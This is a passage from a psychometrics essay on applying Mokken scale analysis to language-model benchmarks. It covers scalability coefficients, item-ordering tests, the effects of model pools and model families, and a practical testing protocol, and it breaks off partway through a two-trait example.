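Like H, H^T equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected errors. In the first response matrix above, which has six language models and five items, models A to E have Guttman patterns, so H^T is 1 without model F. Adding F, which fails the fraction problem but passes the olympiad problem, produces 6 errors where 8.2 are expected, and H^T falls to 0.27. H for the same matrix falls from 1 to 0.04.

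Analysts also use Mokken's cut-offs for H^T. Koopman and Braeken consider an ordering too inconsistent to be useful if H^T is below 0.3, and highly consistent if H^T is at least 0.5. They stress that these labels apply only after the pairwise tests have established an ordering. H^T can be positive even when item response functions cross, so a high value does not show that the ordering is invariant.

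H^T can be low even when the order of item difficulty is the same for every language model, because it depends heavily on how far apart the items are in difficulty. For example, if all models have the same ability on a long benchmark, the order is necessarily the same for all of them. If half the items have a pass probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, the expected covariance between two models' answers is 0.01 and its maximum is 0.25, so H^T is 0.04. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H^T is 0.64, because the wider gap in difficulty makes the order much easier to see in individual answers.

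Koopman and Braeken show another limit of H^T with two sets of six items. In one set, difficulty increases in equal steps, while the other has two blocks of three items with nearly equal difficulty within each block. H^T is 0.47 for both sets. They therefore propose a second coefficient, which compares one respondent's answer to an item with another respondent's answer to a different item in the same block. Dividing this coefficient by H^T gives 0.69 for the evenly spaced items and 0.99 for the two blocks, where almost all of the ordering is between blocks.

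### Two questionnaires where the checks disagree

The Kessler-6 is a six-item questionnaire about psychological distress, such as feeling nervous or hopeless. Zhang and Li (2020) analysed the answers of 6,450 Chinese people aged 60 and over in *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure*. They found no violations of monotonicity and an overall H of 0.58, which makes the questionnaire a strong scale. But H^T was only 0.09, and a test of the item ordering flagged two items, "Depressed" and "Everything was an effort".

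Zhang and Li concluded that monotone homogeneity fits the data and double monotonicity does not. The two flagged items support this conclusion, but the H^T of 0.09 adds little support. Several of the items' curves were almost identical, and the average answers ranged only from 0.41 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. Items this close together would produce a low H^T even if none of their curves crossed.

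The opposite combination also occurs. Koopman and Braeken analysed 210 children's answers to the Norwegian version of a grammar test. The test has 20 blocks of four items, and each block is meant to be harder than the one before. The fifteenth block was much too hard for its position, with 8% correct answers compared with 14 to 22% in the next four blocks. When the researchers moved it to nineteenth place, the block averages showed no significant reversals.

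Not all individual items followed this order. Of the 3,040 pairs of items from different blocks, 69 had a significant reversal, the largest of 44 percentage points. The full set of items therefore does not have an invariant ordering, but H^T was 0.69, well within the range for high consistency. The blocks differ so much in difficulty that children largely agree on the order despite these reversals. With so few children, the software formed only two rest-score groups for 99% of the pairs, so the test may have missed further reversals.

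The claim that blocks of items have the same order of difficulty for every language model is weaker than the same claim about individual items, and it may be more realistic for benchmarks. For example, the problems in MATH have difficulty labels from 1 to 5. An analyst could test whether each level is harder on average than the one below it for both weak and strong language models, without requiring every pair of problems to keep the same order across models.

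### ZipBench's difficulty plots

No published study seems to have reported H^T or a manifest test of item ordering for a language-model benchmark, so the evidence is indirect. The most explicit claim comes from *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for shortening benchmarks using the answers of only six language models. Part of its theory assumes that a single trait governs success and that a model's chance of answering an item correctly never falls as the model's ability minus the item's difficulty increases. Huang and colleagues identify this assumption with Mokken's monotone homogeneity model.

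Read literally, however, the assumption is stronger than monotone homogeneity. If success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, all items have the same curve, shifted sideways, so no two curves can cross and double monotonicity holds. The assumption also rules out the two-parameter model with unequal slopes, which Huang and colleagues present as one of the models it supports.

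To test the assumption, Huang and colleagues ran 20 language models repeatedly on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). For each model, they arranged the items from easiest to hardest and plotted a moving average of its success rates. Success was high on the easy items, dropped around a threshold and stayed low on the hard ones. The threshold came at harder items for stronger models. Huang and colleagues call this "precisely the probabilistic Guttman / Mokken response pattern".

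How much the plots show depends on where the order of difficulty came from. Huang and colleagues estimated it from language models' answers, by fitting

log-odds of success = a_i · b_j − r_j

where a_i and b_j are lists of numbers describing language model i and item j, and r_j is the item's difficulty. They arranged the items by r_j. But the first term also varies between items, and differently for each model, so the fitted equation allows every language model its own order of difficulty. The order by r_j is exactly right only for a hypothetical model whose numbers are all zero.

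Huang and colleagues do not state whether the 20 plotted language models were among those used to estimate r_j. If they were, part of the fall results from estimating r_j with the same models' answers. Suppose 20 models answer every item by tossing a coin, so that no item is harder than another, and an analyst ranks the items by how many models fail them. On average, each model will pass about 69% of the "easiest" tenth of the items and 31% of the "hardest" tenth, because its own coin tosses helped determine the ranking.

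The plotted models may instead be the 20 that Huang and colleagues held out for testing on each of these benchmarks. If so, there is no such circularity, and the falling curves show that items that are hard for one set of language models tend to be hard for others. This is evidence of a shared order only on average. An invariant item ordering requires that no model is more likely to get a harder item right than an easier one, and a moving average cannot show whether individual items break this rule.

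The plots reveal even less about monotonicity, because each one follows one language model across items rather than one item across language models. An invented benchmark of 100 items shows how a plot can look right even when items are faulty. Half of the language models in this example are weak and half are strong.

| Items | Weak models pass | Strong models pass |
|---|---|---|
| 45 easy, sound | 75% | 95% |
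| 5 easy, wrong key | 60% | 40% |
| 45 hard, sound | 20% | 50% |
| 5 hard, wrong key | 30% | 10% |

Weak models' average success falls from 74% on the easy half to 21% on the hard half, and strong models' falls from 90% to 46%. As in Huang and colleagues' plots, both curves fall and the strong models' curve is higher throughout. But ten items violate monotonicity. The item ordering also fails, because weak models do better on the five easy items with wrong answer keys than on the 45 correctly keyed hard items, while strong models do worse on them.

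Huang and colleagues also take the plots as evidence of a single trait. They argue that if a benchmark mixed two skills, some pairs of language models with equal scores should solve entirely different items, and they saw no such pairs. This test is very lenient. In the first response matrix, C and F both score three and the only item both solve is the two-digit sum, but that one shared item is enough to keep them from counting as such a pair.

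The repeated runs could support a much better test. An analyst could use them to estimate each language model's success rate on each item, then check directly whether the harder item in a pair for weaker models is the easier one for stronger models.

### Unequal slopes

Whether two logistic curves with unequal slopes cross within the model pool's range of ability also depends on their difficulties. For slopes a₁ and a₂ and difficulties b₁ and b₂, the curves cross at

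θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

The curves of two items with slopes of 1 and 1.5 and difficulties of −2 and 2 cross at θ = 10, far above any real language model on a scale where most abilities lie between −3 and 3. If the difficulties are 0 and 0.2, the curves cross at 0.6, in the middle of the pool of models. Long benchmarks contain many pairs of items with similar difficulty, so moderate differences in slope should cause many reversals in which item is harder.

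Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, provide some evidence that slopes differ between items. They fitted the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models to the answers of about 100 language models on translated benchmarks. In most of their data sets, the fit improved with each added parameter, but this alone is weak evidence because extra parameters tend to improve the fit. For stronger evidence, they divided the language models into two halves and fitted the two- and three-parameter models separately in each. Within each language, the parameter estimates from the two halves agreed strongly. If all items had the same slope, the estimated differences between slopes would mostly be noise and should not agree across the two halves.

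Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 language models to all 14,042 MMLU items. Difficulties estimated separately in two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. This does not establish that the same items are hardest for every model, because random halves contain the same mixture of weak and strong models. Their average orders would agree just as well if the top quarter of each half had a completely different order from the rest. Testing whether the order is invariant requires comparing groups that differ in ability.

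One of Paquin and Jain's results suggests that the hardest items differ between weak and strong language models. They measured how many steps of reasoning a question appears to require, using only its text, and found that performance drops more for stronger models than for weaker ones as the number of steps increases, even after allowing for guessing. If this holds, a question that requires long reasoning may be slightly easier than a factual question for weak models but harder for strong ones.

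They also found that ability on science and mathematics items correlates at 0.965 with ability on the other items. A correlation this high leaves only a little room for specialization. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.26. With a slope of 1, a language model whose scientific ability is higher by that amount would have a 57% chance of passing a science item if it had a 50% chance of passing an equally difficult non-science item. The order of items close in difficulty could therefore differ between two models with different strengths.

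The order of difficulty may also depend on who developed the language models. That could explain why Hu and colleagues' monotonicity test flagged far more GSM8K items in the mixed set of models than in either Qwen family.

### Translated benchmarks

Dhar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether items keep their properties in translation. They used MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems in eleven languages, and 400 items from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. To compare the item orders across all the languages at once, they computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if the orders are identical. If the eleven orders on MGSM were unrelated, W would be about 1/11, or 0.09.

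| Item property on MGSM | Measurement model | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Rasch | 0.544 | 0.50 |
| Guessing | Three-parameter | 0.408 | 0.35 |
| Slope | Two-parameter | 0.185 | 0.10 |

The order of item difficulty is partly preserved across languages, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the order was more stable for science and medicine than for other subjects. The order of slopes is hardly preserved, so pairs of items whose curves cross in one language may not cross in another.

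The standard deviation of an MGSM item's difficulty rank across languages averages 48.5 places, compared with about 70 if the ranks were random. It differs widely between items, from 2.8 places for the most stable to 91.8 for the least stable.

Dhar and colleagues then tested whether individual items shifted in difficulty relative to English. They used the quarter of items with the most stable ranks as a common reference, which corrects for some languages being harder overall, and compared the Rasch difficulties of the remaining items. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items shifted significantly. If none of the reference items shifted, these are about 36% and 24% of all items. On both benchmarks, the significant shifts changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. The significance test treats the language models as independent,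 so the percentages of shifted items are probably somewhat too high.

These results compare versions of an item rather than groups of language models, so they do not test invariant item ordering. A poor translation can make a problem harder without affecting the order of difficulty in English. The shifts may also have causes other than translation. A language model that is weaker in Swahili than in English has a lower trait level when it answers in Swahili, so items with unequal slopes can change order of difficulty even if every translation is perfect.

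The flat and steep items from the start of this section illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose a language model is at θ = 1 in English and θ = −1 in Swahili. The steep item is easier than the flat item by 0.5 on the log-odds scale in English and harder by 2.5 in Swahili, a shift of 3, although neither item has changed. The Rasch model assumes equal slopes, so someone using a test based on it would attribute the shift to the translation.

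The proportion of shifted items was highest in Swahili and Telugu on MGSM (63% each) and highest in Swahili on Global MMLU (69%). This fits both explanations, because these languages are distant from English and small language models are probably weak in them. Comparing item difficulties between weaker and stronger models in English alone would help to separate the two explanations and test invariant item ordering directly.

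## How should the checks be run when the respondents are language models?

Mokken developed his methods for surveys, in which a researcher typically asks a sample of several hundred people a few dozen questions each. A benchmark study tends to have hundreds or thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models, many of them versions of one another. The same formulas apply, but some results need to be interpreted differently and some default settings no longer work.

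### H depends on the model pool

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe the available language models as a changing, nonrandom selection and add that including more of them does not guarantee a representative pool. The choice of pool can determine whether a benchmark reaches Mokken's threshold of 0.3.

This example uses two Rasch items with a slope of 1 and difficulties of −1 and +1. In each pool below, half of the language models are at the lower of two trait levels and half are at the higher.

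| Trait levels in the pool | Pass the easier item | Pass the harder item | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 72% | 28% | 0.12 |
| −1 and +1 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| −2 and +2 | 61% | 39% | 0.77 |

Every row uses the same items, but by Mokken's labels they are unscalable in the first pool, form a weak scale in the second and form a strong scale in the third.

The overall H of a benchmark depends on nothing but the totals of the response matrix. The covariances of all the pairs of items add up to half the difference between the variance of the scores, V, and the sum of the item variances. Therefore

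H = (V − Σ p_j(1 − p_j)) / (2 Σ p_hard(1 − p_easy))

where p_j is the pass rate of item j and the sum in the denominator runs over all pairs. In the earlier example with items A, C and B, V is 0.96 and the item variances add up to 0.64, so H is 0.32/0.72, or 0.44 as before. For given pass rates, H rises with the spread of the scores. Anyone can compute it from a leaderboard's scores and the items' pass rates. Two response matrices with the same totals always have the same H, however the answers are arranged inside them.

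Faulty rows of data can raise H too. Suppose 20 models whose answers are all marked wrong, perhaps because the grader cannot read their output format, are added to the 100 language models from the first row of the table. H rises from 0.12 to 0.39. The number of Guttman errors stays the same, but the 20 extra failures on the easier item raise the number expected by chance.

An analyst should report the spread of scores alongside H and repeat the calculation in a narrower pool of models. The analyst can select that pool by release date or by score on another benchmark, but not by score on the same benchmark. Among models with similar totals, those that pass one item must fail more of the others, which lowers the correlations between items.

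The same caution applies to other item statistics. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. In an online post about the work, they warn that the item parameters are specific to the set of language models they used and that future models will need a new calibration.

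### Related respondents

Many language models share training data, and many are derived directly from others. Of the 192 in the safety data, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen line. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 6,875 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. It left out merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of existing ones, but most of the rest are probably fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models.

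The usual standard errors assume that every row of the response matrix is an independent draw. If a pool consists of families of m language models, and the answers of two models in the same family to the same item correlate at ρ, the variance of a pass rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the usual formula gives. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 100 language models provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. If the same factor applied to H, the confidence interval for the earlier value of 0.44 would widen from between 0.23 and 0.66 to between about 0.02 and 0.86.

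There is little direct evidence on how often related language models fail the same items. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 1,145 everyday requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. They report that the severity of failure "clusters by model provenance". Two Claude models recognized the problem but complied anyway on 13.5% and 13.2% of the items, and two GPT models did so on 21.7% and 21.1%. However, the rates for three DeepSeek models ranged from 16.1% to 33.2%. These are all overall rates, and two language models can fail equally often on different items, so the figures cannot be used to estimate ρ.

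Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs among 134 language models. In 41 pairs, the two models were so close in ability that a 40-item test could not separate them on any benchmark, and 24 of these pairs came from a single vendor. The two models in such a pair still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 items. Models from the same vendor are therefore not simply copies of each other, although this median also includes the 17 pairs from different vendors. Two entries in the catalogue they used did appear to serve the same language model under different names.

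Shared ancestry can also violate local independence. If one family's training data contain little organic chemistry, its members will do worse on all the chemistry items than other language models of the same general ability. Those items then correlate more strongly than general ability can explain, and widening the standard errors does not fix this.

### Small pools and long benchmarks

Wind recommends Mokken scale analysis for samples too small for parametric models, but its tests still need enough respondents to form rest-score groups. By the usual rule, each group must contain at least a tenth of the sample if there are more than 500 respondents, a fifth if there are 200 to 500, and a third if there are fewer than 200. Each group must also contain at least 50 respondents, so that no single respondent makes up more than 2% of it.

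| Language models | Smallest group allowed | Largest possible number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 1 |
| 134 | 50 | 2 |
| 192 | 64 | 3 |
| 2,211 | 221 | 10 |

With 90 language models, the standard monotonicity check cannot make any comparisons. With 134, it can detect only a fall from the lower half of the pool to the upper half, so it misses any curve that rises and falls again within one half. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) describes 2 to 128 respondents as typical of language-model evaluation, so these limits apply to most studies.

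An analyst can allow smaller groups, but their pass rates are noisier. With two groups of 50 and pass rates near one half, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so an observed drop must reach about 16 points to be significant. The test would detect a true drop of 20 points about two-thirds of the time and a true drop of 10 points only a quarter of the time. With 221 models per group, it would detect the 10-point drop about two-thirds of the time. These figures assume that respondents are independent.

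In the simulations by Crişan, Tendeiro and Meijer described above, the crit value likewise missed most reversed items when there were 100 respondents but almost none when there were 500.

Long benchmarks add the problem of multiple testing. If 500 items all had flat curves, a test at the 5% level would flag about 25 of them by chance. Dividing the level by the number of items prevents this, but then a drop between two groups of 50 has to reach 37 points to be flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged items.

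Small pools of language models also make the best items look better than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into random halves and fitted the two-parameter model in each. The 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half kept on average only 28% of that steepness in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on the similar HarmBench. Priors that pull extreme slopes back raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Mokken's item selection procedure has no such correction, so the H of a scale it selects from a small pool is probably too high. The drop in steepness would probably be larger between different model families, because random halves contain models from the same families.

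### Items that separate nobody

Items that all the language models pass, or all fail, cannot help to rank them. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports tests of six language models on multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six models solved the same 1,118 of the 2,492 items (45%), and none solved another 204 (8%). The ranking of the six therefore depends only on the remaining 1,170 items.

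The share was higher still in the original set of 3,000 items, where all six had solved 1,595, or 53%. Li and Huang then removed 508 items, 477 of which all six had solved.

Whether an item is uninformative also depends on the pool of respondents. Among 192 language models, far fewer items have a unanimous result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only 188 of 5,255 items for having no variation or no valid answers.

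Unanimous items satisfy monotonicity trivially, so reporting that 95% of items passed the check means little if half of them are unanimous. These items do not affect H, because they add neither observed nor expected errors, but they do affect H^T, which measures how consistently language models order the items. In the earlier example, two language models solved 80 and 40 of 100 items with two errors between them, which gave an H^T of 0.75. Adding 100 items that both models solve raises the expected errors from 8 to 14 and H^T to 0.86.

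Kipnis and colleagues screened out items with almost no variation, items with an accuracy above 95%, and items whose correlation with the total score was close to zero. The last rule made sense for building a short benchmark, but before a test of monotonicity it would remove some of the items that the test should detect.

### Guessing

On a question with four options, a language model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of answering correctly. If all items have the same guessing rate, each curve rises from 0.25 instead of 0, but the curves still never decrease and the items keep their order. H falls, however, because correct guesses on hard items create Guttman errors. In the three pools above, it would drop from 0.12, 0.38 and 0.77 to 0.06, 0.18 and 0.42. An analyst should therefore not compare the H of a multiple-choice benchmark with that of an open-answer benchmark.

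Attractive wrong options are a bigger problem because they can make the success rate on an item fall before it rises as ability increases. Weak language models may guess and succeed 25% of the time, while somewhat stronger ones know enough to fall for the wrong option and succeed only 10% of the time.

Li and Huang's results suggest that language models often do worse than guessing on particular items. Six independent guessers would all miss an item 18% of the time. For guessing alone to produce the 204 items that all six language models missed, the models would have had to guess on about 1,150 items and give about 5,200 wrong answers, but they gave only about 4,150 in total. Many of the 204 items must therefore have an attractive wrong option, a wrong key or some other shared cause of failure. A wrong key is a real possibility because language models wrote and verified the answer key, and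 Li and Huang do not document a comprehensive expert review.

The three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, improved the fit on only one of the eight safety benchmarks, judged by the more lenient of two criteria. This is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests, since the safety benchmarks score written responses.

### Linked items and leaked answers

Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage, or near-copies of the same question. Suppose 20 items are split evenly among four passages, and each language model either passes all five items on a passage or fails all five. Half of the models pass the items on any given passage, and results on one passage are unrelated to results on another. Of the 190 pairs of items, the 40 that share a passage have an H of 1 and the rest have an H of 0. The overall H is 0.21, although no trait is common to all 20 items.

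Linked items also distort the rest score. If several near-copies of an item share its wrong key, their results enter its rest score and can hide the falling curve.

To avoid this, the analyst needs to know which items belong together. In Li and Huang's final set, 975 of the 1,038 questions about specific cases come from four books, and some reuse the same birth chart. But the published data omit each item's source, so an outsider would have to work out from the text which items are related.

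Contamination, meaning that test items were part of a language model's training data, creates a similar dependence. Suppose 20% of the models in a pool have memorized the answers to a set of items, and the other models pass each item independently with probability 0.5. H is then 0.17, even though the items measure only memorization. If the models that memorized the answers are otherwise weak, their successes on hard items may instead look like Guttman errors.

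### Repeated answers

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, the setting that should always select the most probable next word. Takayama and Shimizu cite variation across identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo at that setting. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers a second time from 16 endpoints (the addresses through which a provider serves a language model), the new answers did not exactly match the earlier ones.

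Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries of the same model do not create new independent respondents. Truong and colleagues' work on scaling laws includes up to 2,500 answers from each of 12 language models to each of 120 questions, but there are still only 12 respondents. Entering each run as a separate row would make the standard errors far too small.

H also depends on how the runs are combined. In the pool with trait levels of −1 and +1, H is 0.38 for single answers. If the Rasch probabilities describe random variation within each language model, scoring the majority result of five independent answers raises H to 0.89, because it removes most of the chance errors. Majority scoring has no effect if each language model always gives the same answer to an item and the probabilities describe differences between language models. Comparing H for single answers with H for majority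 results on real data would show how many Guttman errors come from variation between runs.

### A protocol

Version 3.1.2 of the R package mokken, published in June 2024, contains most of the necessary functions (Van der Ark and Koopman, 2024). A study could proceed as follows.

1. **Obtain item-level data.** Build one response matrix per benchmark, with the same prompt, grader and number of attempts for every language model. Mark failed requests as missing instead of wrong. `check.monotonicity` does not accept missing values, so the simplest solution is to keep only complete rows. The function `twoway` can fill gaps, but it does so from row and column averages, which builds a common order of difficulty into the data and would bias the test of item ordering.

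2. **Fix the pool and the hypotheses.** Before looking at the answers, write down which language models qualify, how they group into families, which items should form a scale, and what value of H would count as success. Assign some families to exploration and hold out the rest. A distilled model, trained on another model's outputs, may belong to two families, so plan a second analysis with a different grouping.

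3. **Screen rows and items.** Remove duplicate language models, rows with unreadable output and items without variation, and report how many of each there were. Keep one item from each linked group, or add the group's items into one score. Do not remove items for low correlations with the total.

4. **Compute H with intervals that respect families.** `coefH` gives the coefficients for pairs, items and the whole set, with standard errors, and `coefZ` tests them against zero or another lower bound. RDocumentation's *mokken package* lists options in both functions for nested data, which here means language models within families. As a check, draw whole families at random with replacement, recompute H, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. With fewer than about 20 families, even this interval may be too narrow. `aisp` runs the automated item selection,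 preferably at several lower bounds.

5. **Test monotonicity.** Run `check.monotonicity` and look at the plotted curves. If the pool is small, lower the minimum group size through the `minsize` argument and treat the results as exploratory. Correct for the number of items. `check.ca` uses conditional association to look for local dependence.

6. **Test item ordering.** `check.iio` performs the manifest test and computes H^T, while `check.restscore` and `check.pmatrix` run the older checks. For a long benchmark, test a few blocks of items with a predicted order, such as the official difficulty levels, instead of every pair.

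7. **Repeat the tests on the held-out families.** Use the scale, the order of difficulty and the flagged items from the exploration families without changing them. Because the order now comes from other data, chance differences between items with similar pass rates no longer determine which item counts as harder. Kipnis and colleagues also held out a tenth of their language models, but they stratified the split by score, not by family, so close relatives could end up on both sides.

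8. **Compare the results with simulated data.** Generate data that satisfy the Rasch model and data with two traits, using the same numbers of language models and items, and run the same tests on both.

Step 8 doesn't require estimating any parameters. Under the Rasch model, all response matrices with the same row and column totals are equally likely. An analyst can therefore start with the real matrix and find two language models and two items where one language model passes only the first item and the other passes only the second. Exchanging their answers on both items leaves every total unchanged. After enough such exchanges, the matrix is a random draw from the Rasch model with those totals. Avoiding parameter estimation is useful because estimation can fail. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, report that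 mirt, a standard R package, did not converge for the two-parameter model on four of six large benchmarks.

The exchanges cannot change H or H^T, which depend only on the totals, so the comparison uses the numbers and sizes of the violations in steps 5 and 6. If the real data have 40 flagged items and the Rasch matrices typically have 35, few of the flags need an explanation beyond chance under the Rasch model. The exchanges also remove any extra similarity between models in the same family, so a simulation with added family effects would be a fairer comparison for a pool with large families.

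For the two-trait data, the analyst gives each simulated language model two abilities, correlated at 0.6 in one run and 0.9 in another, and divides the items between the abilities by content. If the checks flag these data no more often than the Rasch data, passing the checks is not evidence against a second trait.

### Public data for a first study

| Data | Language models | Items | Main difficulty |
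|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version (Kipnis and colleagues) | 6,875, of which 5,055 took all six benchmarks | 28,632 | Many close relatives |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version (Qu and colleagues) | 2,211 | 541 to 12,032 in each of six benchmarks | Evaluations end in December 2024 |
| Safety benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | 192 | 5,255 | Automated graders, small pool |

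The two leaderboard sets have enough rows for ten rest-score groups, and the safety set has newer language models. The Stanford data set described earlier has 180 language models, slightly fewer than the safety set, and its highest-scoring ones date from 2024. Combining rows from different sources is risky. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM together and found systematic shifts in ability between the two evaluation procedures.

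None of the parametric studies of these data can replace a monotonicity check. Qu and colleagues restrict slopes to be zero or positive, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a prior that allows only positive slopes. A question on which better language models do worse would therefore receive a slope near zero instead of a negative one.

### Safety and honesty items

The safety set contains one answer per language model and item, collected at temperature zero. After screening, 5,067 items remain.

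| Benchmark | Tests | Grader | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Text matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
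| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Text matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | BLEURT-20, a trained measure of text similarity | 817 |

Of the 192 language models, 169 answered all eight benchmarks, and 134 have a valid score on every item. Analyzing each benchmark separately would exclude fewer models.

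The eight benchmarks should not go into one scale. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the language models' eight ability estimates and fitted very poorly, with a misfit index of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for the general factor in *AI Cartography*. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlate at about −0.7 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because language models that refuse more requests do worse on OR-Bench-Hard and better on the other two. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that 1 always means a refusal might produce a good scale of strictness, but a higher position on it would no longer mean safer or better behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are better candidates for a joint scale, since their abilities correlate at 0.89.

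Within each benchmark, the item slopes differ by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests reject equal slopes on all eight. Monotone homogeneity could still hold, but an invariant item ordering is unlikely unless the item difficulties are far apart.

Scoring truthfulness or honesty as 0 or 1 takes more decisions than scoring arithmetic, starting with how to treat hedged answers, partly true answers and refusals. If "I don't know" counts as truthful, a language model that always gives that answer gets a perfect score, and the items measure caution. If it counts as untruthful, the items partly measure knowledge. Leaving such answers out creates missing values, and which values are missing probably depends on how cautious the language model is.

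Grading errors also affect H. A grader that reverses 10% of all scores at random would lower H from 0.38 to 0.19 in the second of the three pools above. Systematic errors can raise H instead. If the grader favours short answers, terse language models gain on many items at once, and H rises for a reason unrelated to truthfulness. Before running the checks, people should grade a sample of answers from both weak and strong language models to see whether the grader's error rate differs between them.

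Honesty also has to be scored differently from truthfulness. A language model that repeats a common misconception gives a false answer, but the answer is dishonest only if it contradicts what that language model states when nothing in the prompt favours a lie. A 0/1 honesty score therefore needs at least two answers per item, one to a neutral question and one under pressure to deceive. If a language model's neutral answers to an item vary from run to run, it has no valid honesty score on that item. TruthfulQA has only one answer per question, so it can support a scale of truthfulness but not one of honesty.

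## What may one conclude when a benchmark passes or fails?

If a benchmark satisfies monotone homogeneity, language models with more correct answers tend to be higher on the latent trait. For any trait level t, the share of models above t among those with the same score never falls as the score rises. Psychometricians call this property stochastic ordering of the latent trait by the score. It is the formal justification for ranking language models by their number of correct answers, and it holds even if the item response curves have unequal slopes or cross.

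### Why more correct answers point to a higher trait level

Suppose half the models in a pool are weak and half are strong. Weak models pass three items with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and strong models pass them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Under local independence, the scores have the following distribution.

| Correct answers | Weak models with this score | Strong models with this score | Strong divided by weak | Share of strong models at this score |
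|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% | 0.13 | 11% |
| 1 | 42% | 14% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 42% | 49% | 1.17 | 54% |
| 3 | 8% | 36% | 4.50 | 82% |

The share of strong models rises with every additional correct answer. Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, gives a short proof that this always happens, provided no pass probability is exactly 0 or 1. It works with odds, meaning the probability of passing an item divided by the probability of failing it:

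1. For every possible choice of s items, multiply the odds of those items, then add up the products. Call the sum S_s. By local independence, the probability of exactly s correct answers is S_s times the probability of failing every item.
2. The probability of failing every item cancels when one divides the probability of s + 1 correct answers by the probability of s. What remains is S_{s+1} / S_s. For two correct answers against one, this is 5.25/5.25 = 1 for the weak models and 49/14 = 3.5 for the strong ones.
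3. Raising the odds on any item never lowers S_{s+1} / S_s. By monotonicity, a model at a higher trait level has at least the same odds on every item, so its ratio is at least as high.
4. The fourth column of the table therefore never falls as the score rises. By Bayes' theorem, the share of strong models never falls either. The argument works for any two trait levels, so the whole distribution of the trait moves up with the score.

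The result answers a question from Jane Loevinger, whose coefficient Mokken later adopted. Ghurye and Wallace first proved the result in 1959, and *Two-group classification in latent trait theory* (Grayson, 1988) gave a direct proof for smooth item response functions. Hemker and his colleagues then explained what it implies for ordering people by their scores. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2025), most psychometricians ignored Grayson's paper and continued to believe that only the Rasch model justified using the number of correct answers.

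The result concerns groups of language models with the same score, so it does not guarantee that the higher scorer in any particular pair is the stronger model. When a model with one correct answer and a model with two are drawn from the pool above, the higher scorer is strong and the lower scorer weak in 40% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 12%. In the remaining pairs, both models are at the same level.

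Longer benchmarks make such mistakes rarer, but small leads remain unreliable. With 500 items and pass rates near 80%, the difference between two language models' pass rates can have a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. A one-point lead is then weak evidence that the leading model is better, even if the benchmark satisfies monotone homogeneity.

### A benchmark with two traits that passes

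The checks in the earlier sections test only consequences of monotone homogeneity. A benchmark that violates the measurement model can have the same consequences.

Suppose a benchmark has five law items and five chemistry items. Half of the language models are good at law and half are good at chemistry, with 90% of the models either good at both subjects or bad at both. A model passes an item with probability 0.9 if it is good at that subject and 0.2 if it is not.

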